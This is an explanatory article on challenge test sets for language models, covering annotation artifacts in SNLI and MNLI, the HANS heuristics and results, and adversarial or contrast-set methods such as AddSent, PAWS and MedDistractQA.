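# Challenge test sets for language models, and the hidden correlations they may carry

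## What are challenge sets, and what problem were they built to solve?

A challenge set is a collection of test items for a language model, a computer program that learns statistical patterns from text. The makers of a challenge set suspect models of using a shortcut, a rule that often gives the right answer but is not the skill the task should test, so they include items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the best-known challenge set. Much of the early work concerns a single task, natural language inference, and followed the discovery in 2018 that models could answer most test items correctly after reading only half of each one.

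### The task and its two large datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or leave it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, illustrated the three labels with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

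| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | It must be true if the premise is true. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | It may or may not be true. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The task appealed to researchers because it seemed to test only reading. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argued that the only hard machine-learning problem a system needs to solve to succeed at it is representing what sentences mean.

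Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from captions of photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read captions without seeing the photographs and wrote one new sentence per label for each caption. This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers chose a label, and a label with at least three of the five votes, counting the original writer's, became the official answer.

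Williams and colleagues collected the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) in much the same way. It has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government documents. Researchers still use both datasets. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on them.

### What a held-out test can and cannot catch

A model learns NLI from training data, a large set of labelled pairs. Researchers then measure it on held-out test data, which are pairs they left out of training. A model that had only memorised its training pairs would do badly on new ones. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 SNLI pairs for testing and another 10,000 for development, where researchers compare versions of a model. They also made sure that no photograph caption appeared in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

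This precaution keeps a model from scoring well by memorising pairs, but it doesn't remove patterns that come from the writers' habits. The same pool of workers wrote the training and test sentences, following the same instructions. If they tend to use a certain word when they need a contradiction, that word will be associated with contradiction in both sets, and a model that has learned the association will score higher on the test.

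Two groups showed in 2018 how much models could gain from such correlations. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each one as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. The label describes how the hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. Always choosing the most frequent label would have been right on 34.3% of SNLI's test items, but the classifier was right on 67.0%. Two other types of classifier gave similar results.

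Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network that also read only hypotheses. The best system at the time, which had access to both sentences, scored 89.3%. The hypothesis alone therefore covered more than 60% of the distance between the most-frequent-label score and the best published one. This made the best system's score, by itself, poor evidence of inference, though it does not prove that the system got its score in this way. Results were similar for later pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of general text before they are trained on the task. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports that one such model, ELECTRA-small, scored 69.37% from hypotheses alone and 88.32% with both sentences.

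MNLI was less affected, but the classifier of Gururangan and colleagues still scored 53.9% on test items from genres that also occur in the training data, and 52.3% on items from the five genres that do not. Always choosing the most frequent label would have scored about 35% in each case. The second part of the test exists to check whether models cope with unfamiliar text, yet the classifier did almost as well on it. The new genres changed the premises, but crowdworkers still wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, and most of the clues to the label remained.

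Poliak and colleagues found this weakness in six of the ten datasets they tested, where a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most frequent label. The largest gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses on request. Poliak and colleagues also pointed out that a model can sometimes succeed legitimately without the premise. For example, one dataset asks whether the participants in an event were sentient, and a model may answer using general knowledge that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, rather than by inference from the premise.

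### Where the give-aways come from

Workers who have to write many sentences in little time reuse a few strategies. To write a contradiction in SNLI, a worker can describe the person in the photograph as asleep, which conflicts with almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues found "sleeping" among the words most typical of contradictions, along with "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or a purpose, which made the sentences longer. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, where the example about the two dogs has "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed sentence and a purpose clause in its neutral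 one.

Poliak and colleagues measured the strength of such a give-away as the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

When three labels are equally frequent, a word that doesn't help predict the label appears with each one about a third of the time. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted the SNLI training items that contain "nobody" and found 2,368 contradictions and only 13 items with another label, so the share of contradictions is 0.995. The word predicts the label almost perfectly in the test set too. But a sentence with "nobody" in it doesn't have to contradict the sentence it is paired with. For example, "The street is empty" entails "Nobody is in the street".

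A single word of this kind accounts for very little. The 2,381 items with "nobody" are less than half a percent of the training data, and Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most revealing words are not very frequent. A model that sees only the hypothesis has to combine many cues, weak and strong, to score 67%, so deleting the most revealing words is unlikely to repair a dataset.

### How a challenge set separates a shortcut from a skill

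Suppose a rule gives the right label for 90% of the training items and 90% of the ordinary test items. A model that follows the rule makes few training errors, so training does little to teach it anything else. A large model can even reach a perfect training score without learning the skill by memorising the remaining training items, a tendency that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes.

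Suppose two models take an ordinary test of 1,000 items. The first uses only the rule. The second has the skill but gets one item in ten wrong, whether or not the rule fits the item.

| Model | Correct where the rule is right (900 items) | Correct where the rule is wrong (100 items) | Ordinary test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule only | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Has the skill, with some errors | 810 | 90 | 90% |

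Both models get the same score on the ordinary test, but on a test made only of the 100 items in the middle column, the first scores 0% and the second 90%. A model that had mastered the skill perfectly would stand out on the ordinary test too, but real labels are too uncertain to rely on that much. In SNLI, individual annotators' labels agreed with the official answer 89.0% of the time, so a score of 90% would look excellent.

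Gururangan and colleagues made this kind of comparison on real data. They split the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly ("easy") and items that it had not ("hard"), then tested three strong NLI models that read both sentences. The models scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the easy items and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the hard ones. On the hard items, they did much better than both blind guessing and the hypothesis-only classifier, which scores zero there by construction, so they must have made some use of the premise. Real models tend to fall between the two rows of the table, so their scores are harder to interpret than the invented ones.

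### Terms that are easy to confuse

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct label that exists in a dataset but isn't part of the task. For example, the link between "nobody" and contradiction exists in SNLI whether or not a model learns it. A shortcut is a model's reliance on such a link to choose its answers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the same distinction, which matters in practice because researchers can find a spurious correlation by counting words but have to test a model to find a shortcut.

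An artifact is a spurious correlation that arises from the way people made the dataset. Other spurious correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data. For example, water birds appear against water more often than land birds do, so a classifier trained to tell them apart in photographs may learn to use the background. Whether this correlation counts as spurious depends on the task, since the background would be the right thing to use for identifying habitats.

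Researchers disagree about whether a correlation's strength should matter in deciding if it is spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious feature as one that does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The example of "nobody" supports this second view, because if the 13 exceptions disappeared from SNLI, the word would predict contradiction perfectly in the training data but would still not be a reason for the answer.

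The field has no settled vocabulary. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as names for what hypothesis-only models exploit, but uses "hypothesis-only bias" instead. In this literature, "bias" usually has the statistical meaning Serrano and colleagues give it, a correlation between single features of the input and the label, and does not imply prejudice against anyone. SNLI has both problems, since earlier research also found gender and racial stereotypes in its hypotheses. Both senses can apply to the same model, such as a credit-scoring model that relies on an applicant's race, but a model that predicts "contradiction" whenever the input contains "nobody" is biased only in the statistical sense.

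Many researchers compare such models to Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to its questioners' involuntary movements. When he hid the questioner from the horse, its answers went wrong. A challenge set similarly keeps the task but breaks the link between the cue and the right answer.

The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* describes a case from outside NLI. Niven and Kao tested BERT, a leading language model of the time, on choosing which of two assumptions made an argument valid. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. It still reached 71% when it saw only the assumptions, without the argument, and words such as "not" helped predict the answer. When Niven and Kao built a version of the test in which such words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy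 fell to chance.

### Two claims about the method

The case for challenge sets depends on the claim that a lower score on such a set reveals a shortcut. That inference is safe in the invented example with two models, because we are told how each model works. With a real model, researchers have only the score, and the challenge set may differ from the ordinary test in ways other than the one they intended.

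Serrano and colleagues also claim that new test sets very likely contain undetected correlations of their own. Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" would create a new artifact, because the word would then point to the other two labels. A dataset can also pass a known check and still contain such a correlation. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an altered version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on it, but a model that also reads the premise can get every item right without any inference.

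## How was HANS built, and what did it find?

McCoy and colleagues suspected that NLI models rely on three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. A low overall score on a hard test can have many causes, so they designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to make a model that uses one of these shortcuts fail on known parts of the set and succeed on the rest.

### Three nested shortcuts

All three are rules for answering "entailment" by comparing the words of the two sentences:

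- **Lexical overlap heuristic:** answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, in any order.
- **Subsequence heuristic:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- **Constituent heuristic:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a constituent of the premise, meaning a group of words that forms a complete unit in its grammar, such as a clause.

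Each rule gives the right answer for some pairs of sentences and the wrong answer for others.

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | non-entailment |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. | The student called the judge. | entailment |
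| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | non-entailment |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | entailment |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | non-entailment |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. In the last row, "the actor slept" is a clause of the premise, so it is also an unbroken run of the premise's words, and all of its words occur in the premise. The reverse does not hold. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run in "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it isn't a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the subject of "danced" is the senator. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic will therefore fail on non-entailed items of all three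 kinds.

### Why MNLI might teach these shortcuts

McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training set for items to which the heuristics apply. In 2,158 items, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise and the label is entailment, which supports the lexical overlap heuristic. Only 261 items contradict it, so following the heuristic would give the right label for 89% of these items. The counts are 1,274 to 72 for the subsequence heuristic and 1,004 to 58 for the constituent heuristic, so each is right for about 95% of the items it applies to. Each of these two heuristics is a special case of the one before it, so the larger counts include the smaller ones.

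The imbalance probably comes from how crowdworkers write. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when they needed an entailed sentence. A worker who needs a contradiction has little reason to rearrange the premise into a sentence like "The lawyer visited the doctors".

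The 261 items that contradict the shortcut may do little to discourage it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, while still relying on word overlap everywhere else. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training items that contradict the overlap shortcut without this negation cue, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" paired with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

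An earlier pilot study suggests that models do learn the negation shortcut. In *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) tested five neural networks on 88 pairs of one type, in which a premise like "They heard the miners were prepared to fight" does not entail "They heard the miners". The networks were right on 3% to 24% of the pairs. Most of their correct answers were for premises containing a negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance", where the negation is unrelated to the reason for the label. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3%.

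The 2,419 items with complete word overlap make up only about 0.6% of MNLI's training data, so a rule that applies only to them can't account for much of a model's MNLI score. The models may have learned more from a looser association between high word overlap and entailment, which these counts don't measure.

### Templates and controls

McCoy and colleagues generated the items from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

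Each heuristic has ten templates, and it gives the right answer for five and the wrong answer for the other five. Each template has 1,000 items, which makes 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The items whose correct answer is "entailment" are necessary because without them a model that always answered "non-entailment" would get a perfect score. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, with 100% on those items and 0% on the rest.

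To keep its three parts separate, HANS leaves out of the lexical overlap items any hypothesis that is a subsequence or constituent of its premise, and leaves out of the subsequence items any hypothesis that is a constituent. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so HANS has no items with little word overlap.

Two further controls rule out other explanations for a right or wrong answer:

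- **Plausibility.** A model could reject "The book read the student" simply because books don't read, without comparing it with the premise. The vocabulary therefore consists mostly of nouns that make sense as the subject of every verb or as the object of every verb that takes one, which is why HANS is full of doctors, judges and senators who call, see and help each other. Some templates needed extra words, which McCoy and colleagues chose by hand.
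- **Verb frames.** "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only recognise this if it knows that a whole clause can follow "believed". McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in every relevant pattern.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, instead of MNLI's three, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in many of its items. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" doesn't rule out that the actor also helped the judge, which suggests the label neutral. But a reader would normally take the premise to suggest that the actor did not help the judge, and this could count as a contradiction under the loose definition that annotators use.

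The models still chose among three labels, and McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Adding the two labels' scores together or merging the labels before training made little difference. If anything, the conversion favours the models on non-entailed items, since picking one of the three labels at random would get two thirds of them right.

### How four models did in 2019

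McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Three of them represent sentences in different ways, each of which might encourage a different heuristic. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". ESIM processes the words in sequence. SPINN combines them according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure. The fourth model, BERT, was the only pretrained one.

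The scores below are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Subsequence, entailed | Constituent, entailed | Overlap, non-entailed | Subsequence, non-entailed | Constituent, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

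All four models did nearly perfectly on the entailed items. On the non-entailed ones, nine of the twelve scores are below 10% and none is above 16%. The models answered "entailment" almost every time, as a model that follows the heuristics would. If unfamiliar sentences had simply confused them into guessing between the two labels, they would have scored about 50%. Overall scores would hide this pattern, because BERT's average over the six parts is about 55%, which looks much like guessing.

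SPINN did best on the non-entailed subsequence items. Its parse trees may have helped, because in these items the words of the hypothesis don't form a unit in the premise's tree. But its lead is only a few percentage points. BERT's lead on the lexical overlap items is larger and suggests that it made some use of word order.

BERT also did better on constituent items than on subsequence items, even though the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the constructions they chose for the subsequence items may be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad heuristic but make exceptions for some kinds of constituent.

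The results for individual constructions support the idea of exceptions. HANS often has an entailed construction that resembles a non-entailed one, so it is possible to check whether BERT tells them apart:

| Construction | Non-entailed example | BERT, non-entailed | BERT, similar entailed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | The actor and the doctor saw the artist. / The actor saw the doctor. | 39% | 77% |
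| Subject and object swapped | The judge called the lawyer. / The lawyer called the judge. | 0% | no close match |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 100% |
| Clause under "if" or a similar word | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. / The doctor resigned. | 49% | 100% |
| Clause outside the "if" clause | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 0% | 100% |
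| Clause under a verb such as "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. / The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% | 99% |

BERT's 39% accuracy on non-entailed conjunctions may partly reflect a general tendency to reject sentences of this kind. It also rejected 23% of the entailed conjunctions, such as the inference from "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" to "The secretaries saw the actors".

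The result for "if" is stronger evidence that BERT learned something, because BERT rejected about half of the clauses that followed a word like "if" but accepted every clause that followed a word like "because". However, it never rejected the main clause of a conditional sentence, even though a conditional doesn't assert either of its clauses. BERT seems to have learned something about clauses that directly follow "if", rather than what a conditional means.

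### Could people do the task?

If people also fail on these items, a model's failure is only weak evidence that it relies on shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave a sample of HANS to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They divided the set into 114 categories, took 20 items from each and collected five judgments per item. Each worker also answered ten very easy control items, such as a sentence paired with itself. Of the 200 workers, 105 got at least one control item wrong, and the researchers discarded their answers.

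The remaining 95 were right 76% of the time. Workers from the same website had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people too. Some of its constructions are known to mislead readers. In one psychological experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterward that Jerry had played the violin.

People's errors, however, followed a different pattern from the models'. The workers were right on 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the non-entailed ones, while BERT was right on at least 95% of the entailed items in each part and at most 16% of the non-entailed ones. If the workers had relied on word overlap, they would have made most of their errors on the non-entailed items. Carelessness or difficult wording would better explain why their errors were spread almost evenly.

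Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project scored 97% on average, each judging one item per category. Three people are a small sample, but their agreement with the official labels makes it unlikely that labeling mistakes caused the models' low scores.

### Was the architecture or the training data to blame?

A model might fail on HANS because its architecture, the way it represents and combines words, can't capture the necessary grammar. Or it may be able to capture that grammar but not have learned from MNLI that the task requires it. McCoy and colleagues found evidence for both explanations but favored the second.

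Architecture clearly matters for DA, which has no access to word order. It may also explain why SPINN did somewhat better than ESIM and DA on the subsequence and constituent items, since all three learned from the same data. MNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics if SPINN could use it.

The main evidence for blaming the data comes from BERT. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object, but it got every HANS item that swaps the two wrong. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, a small dataset compared with BERT's original training text, had erased this ability. They concluded that training on MNLI had not taught BERT to apply it to inference. Adding HANS-like items to the training data also sharply raised the scores of most of the models.

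Min and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. If BERT already represents grammar but doesn't use it, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others. If it lacks that knowledge, each construction should need many examples of its own. They paired sentences from MNLI with versions that swapped the subject and object, so "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" was paired with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added up to 1,215 of these pairs to the training data, labelled as non-entailment.

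With the largest number of added pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed about the same. (The 28% is higher than the 16% in the table above because it comes from 100 training runs of BERT, and results on HANS vary between runs.) About 400 pairs, or 0.1% of the training data, were enough for a perfect score on subject-object swaps. BERT also improved on constructions that were absent from the added pairs. For example, accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailed items with relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" paired with "The banker called the tourists". Adding pairs with shuffled words in both sentences and random labels did not help, so the improvement depended on examples in which grammar mattered.

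These results mostly support the view that the problem lay in the data. But BERT became less accurate on entailed items with full overlap, so some of the improvement may have come from BERT answering "non-entailment" more readily. It still got only 13% of non-entailed passives right after the largest addition, and Min and colleagues accept that it may lack the knowledge needed for passives.

BERT still fails in the same way when researchers repeat the original training. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that a BERT model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap items. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that their retrained BERT answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items and scored 52% overall. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 82% on HANS when they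 gave it a short instruction and no further training.

An earlier large model had already shown some of the grammatical knowledge that BERT seemed to lack. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It was trained only to predict the next word of a text, and its prompt included 32 examples of the task. On HANS, it showed clear signs of using the order of subject and object, relative clauses and the passive voice. This fits the view that fine-tuning on MNLI encourages the shortcuts, but doesn't prove it, because these models also differ from BERT in size, architecture and amount of training text.

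## What other ways are there to build such a set?

HANS uses templates, which give close control over each item but produce sentences that don't read much like ordinary text. Other researchers start from existing text and add a sentence to it, rearrange its words, or edit it so that the right answer changes.

### Adding a distracting sentence

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text in an accompanying paragraph, usually in a sentence that resembles the question. Wang and Bansal (*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, 2018) point out that training therefore rarely penalises a model for simply choosing the sentence most similar to the question.

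To test for this shortcut, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to each paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" Given the original paragraph, a model called BiDAF Ensemble correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," the model answered "Jeff Dean".

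Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they are:

1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", so that the new sentence will not answer the original question.
2. **Invent a fake answer.** The program has a stock answer for each of 26 types of answer, such as a person or a date. For this question it supplies "Central Park".
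3. **Join them into a statement.** About 50 hand-written rules turn questions into statements. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people correct it.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

This leaves up to five versions of the sentence. AddSent tries each one on the model under test and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random without running the model.

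Jia and Liang scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model answers "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The answer "Jeff Dean" scores 0. A model's overall score is its average F1 over all questions, written as a percentage.

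Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4% under AddSent. The same models averaged about 47% under AddOneSent, so roughly a quarter of the drop under AddSent came from choosing the worst sentence for each model. Choosing the worst case also lowers human scores, because someone who sees five versions of a question has five chances to make a mistake. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% under AddSent, but only to 89.2% under AddOneSent.

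The wrong answers are better evidence of the shortcut than the lower scores. Jia and Liang looked at questions that their four main models had answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these cases, the model took its new answer from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The models also answered correctly despite the added sentence more often when the question was short. This would be expected from models that match words, because changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with it.

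Sharing words with the question can't be the whole explanation, however. In another test, a search program added ten common English words, chosen to mislead the model rather than to resemble the question. Average F1 for the four models still fell from 75.7% to 46.1%.

Researchers now use the same design on large language models. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduced *MedDistractQA*, which adds a sentence to questions from a medical exam. GPT-4o wrote the added sentences, each of which uses a term from a wrong option, either in a non-medical sense or about someone other than the patient. In one item, a man has slurred speech and smells of alcohol, and his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o chose low blood sugar as the cause of the man's symptoms and cited the candy as evidence. Sentences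 about other people lowered accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model.

Distractors can lower a model's score much more when they resemble useful information. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds several kinds of distractor to existing tests. On one test that requires combining information from several documents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% without distractors, 81.0% with random documents, and 33.0% with "hard negatives", which are texts that look relevant but don't help.

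### Rearranging the words

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests for a shortcut much like the lexical overlap heuristic, but on a different task, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. A model that follows this shortcut answers "paraphrase" whenever the two sentences contain the same words, so it would treat "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as having the same meaning.

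The usual training data does little to teach a model that sentences with the same words can differ in meaning. Quora Question Pairs has 400,000 pairs of questions, but only about 1,000 pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore generated new pairs from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences.

The word-swapping program first labels each word with its part of speech, or marks it as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then rearranges the sentence's words, placing each one only in a position with the same label. For example, "bad" and "good" can trade places because both are adjectives. A language model scores how natural the candidates are, and the program keeps the best one if its score is close enough to the original's. Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable pair. Hand-written rules removed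 most pairs in which the program had only reordered a list, since "A and B" usually means the same as "B and A".

People then corrected or rejected the generated sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. Among the swapped pairs, 67% of those from Quora and 88% of those from Wikipedia were not paraphrases.

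A set made only of swapped pairs would reward a model for rejecting any pair with a changed word order. To get more paraphrases, the researchers used back-translation, in which one program translates a Wikipedia sentence into German and another translates it back into English. They kept the five best results at each stage, which gave up to 25 versions of each sentence, and selected versions that shared nearly all their words with the original, favouring changes in order. For example, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" became "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". About 95% of the resulting pairs were paraphrases.

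BERT, trained on Quora Question Pairs, scored 90.5% on that dataset's test set and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs from Quora. Since about 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, BERT did little better than a model that always answers "paraphrase". When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0% and its score on the Quora Question Pairs test set stayed the same.

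The score after training should be compared with a different baseline, the score of about 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". A model could learn to do this from the added pairs, since most of them are not paraphrases. BERT did clearly better than this baseline, but the Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, reached only 67.4%.

The labels are more balanced in the Wikipedia part, where 44% of the pairs are paraphrases. After training on PAWS pairs from Wikipedia, BERT scored 90.4% there and Decomposable Attention 57.1%, barely more than it would have scored by calling every pair a non-paraphrase. When the researchers gave Decomposable Attention word representations that depend on the surrounding sentence, its accuracy rose to 68.6%. These results support their claim that PAWS measures sensitivity to word order, because a model that couldn't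 represent order learned almost nothing from the extra examples.

### Editing real test items

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small edits to the test items of existing datasets, which in most cases the experts had built themselves. The edits do not target one particular shortcut. They usually change the correct label but leave most of the text alone, so a model that relies on a cue in the unedited text will tend to give the same answer as before. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

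One of the datasets, MATRES, asks which of two events happened first:

| Version | Sentence | First event |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut. | picked |
| New word order | Once Colonel Collins was picked as a NASA astronaut, she followed a normal progression. | picked |
| New conjunction | Colonel Collins followed a normal progression before she was picked as a NASA astronaut. | followed |

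A model that assumes events happen in the order in which a sentence mentions them would get the last two versions right, an accuracy of 67%. It would still fail on the set as a whole, which Gardner and colleagues capture with a measure they call consistency:

consistency = sets with every item correct / all sets

The original item counts as part of its set. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points, and consistency ranged from 8.0% to 78.8%. Six of the ten results appear below, with scores in the measure that Gardner and colleagues used for each dataset:

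| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| DROP | Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
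| MC-TACO | Common-sense questions about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The results for UD English show what consistency adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" attaches to "talks", but in the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". Each contrast set is a pair like this, and the three scores together imply that the model got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the pairs. Since each phrase has only two plausible places to attach, the model was mostly giving the same answer to both sentences. It seems to have relied on the words before the phrase and largely ignored the phrase itself.

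Edited items could also be harder than the originals. To check this, researchers answered items from four of the datasets whose edits they had not written. From the original to the edited items, their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, so difficulty explains little of the models' losses there. On Quoref, which asks whom or what a word such as "he" refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder questions may explain some of the model's loss.

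Most edits took one to three minutes, but those for UD English took 10 to 15 because few sentences could be changed in the required way. The experts wrote the edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the sets would not reflect one model's particular weaknesses.

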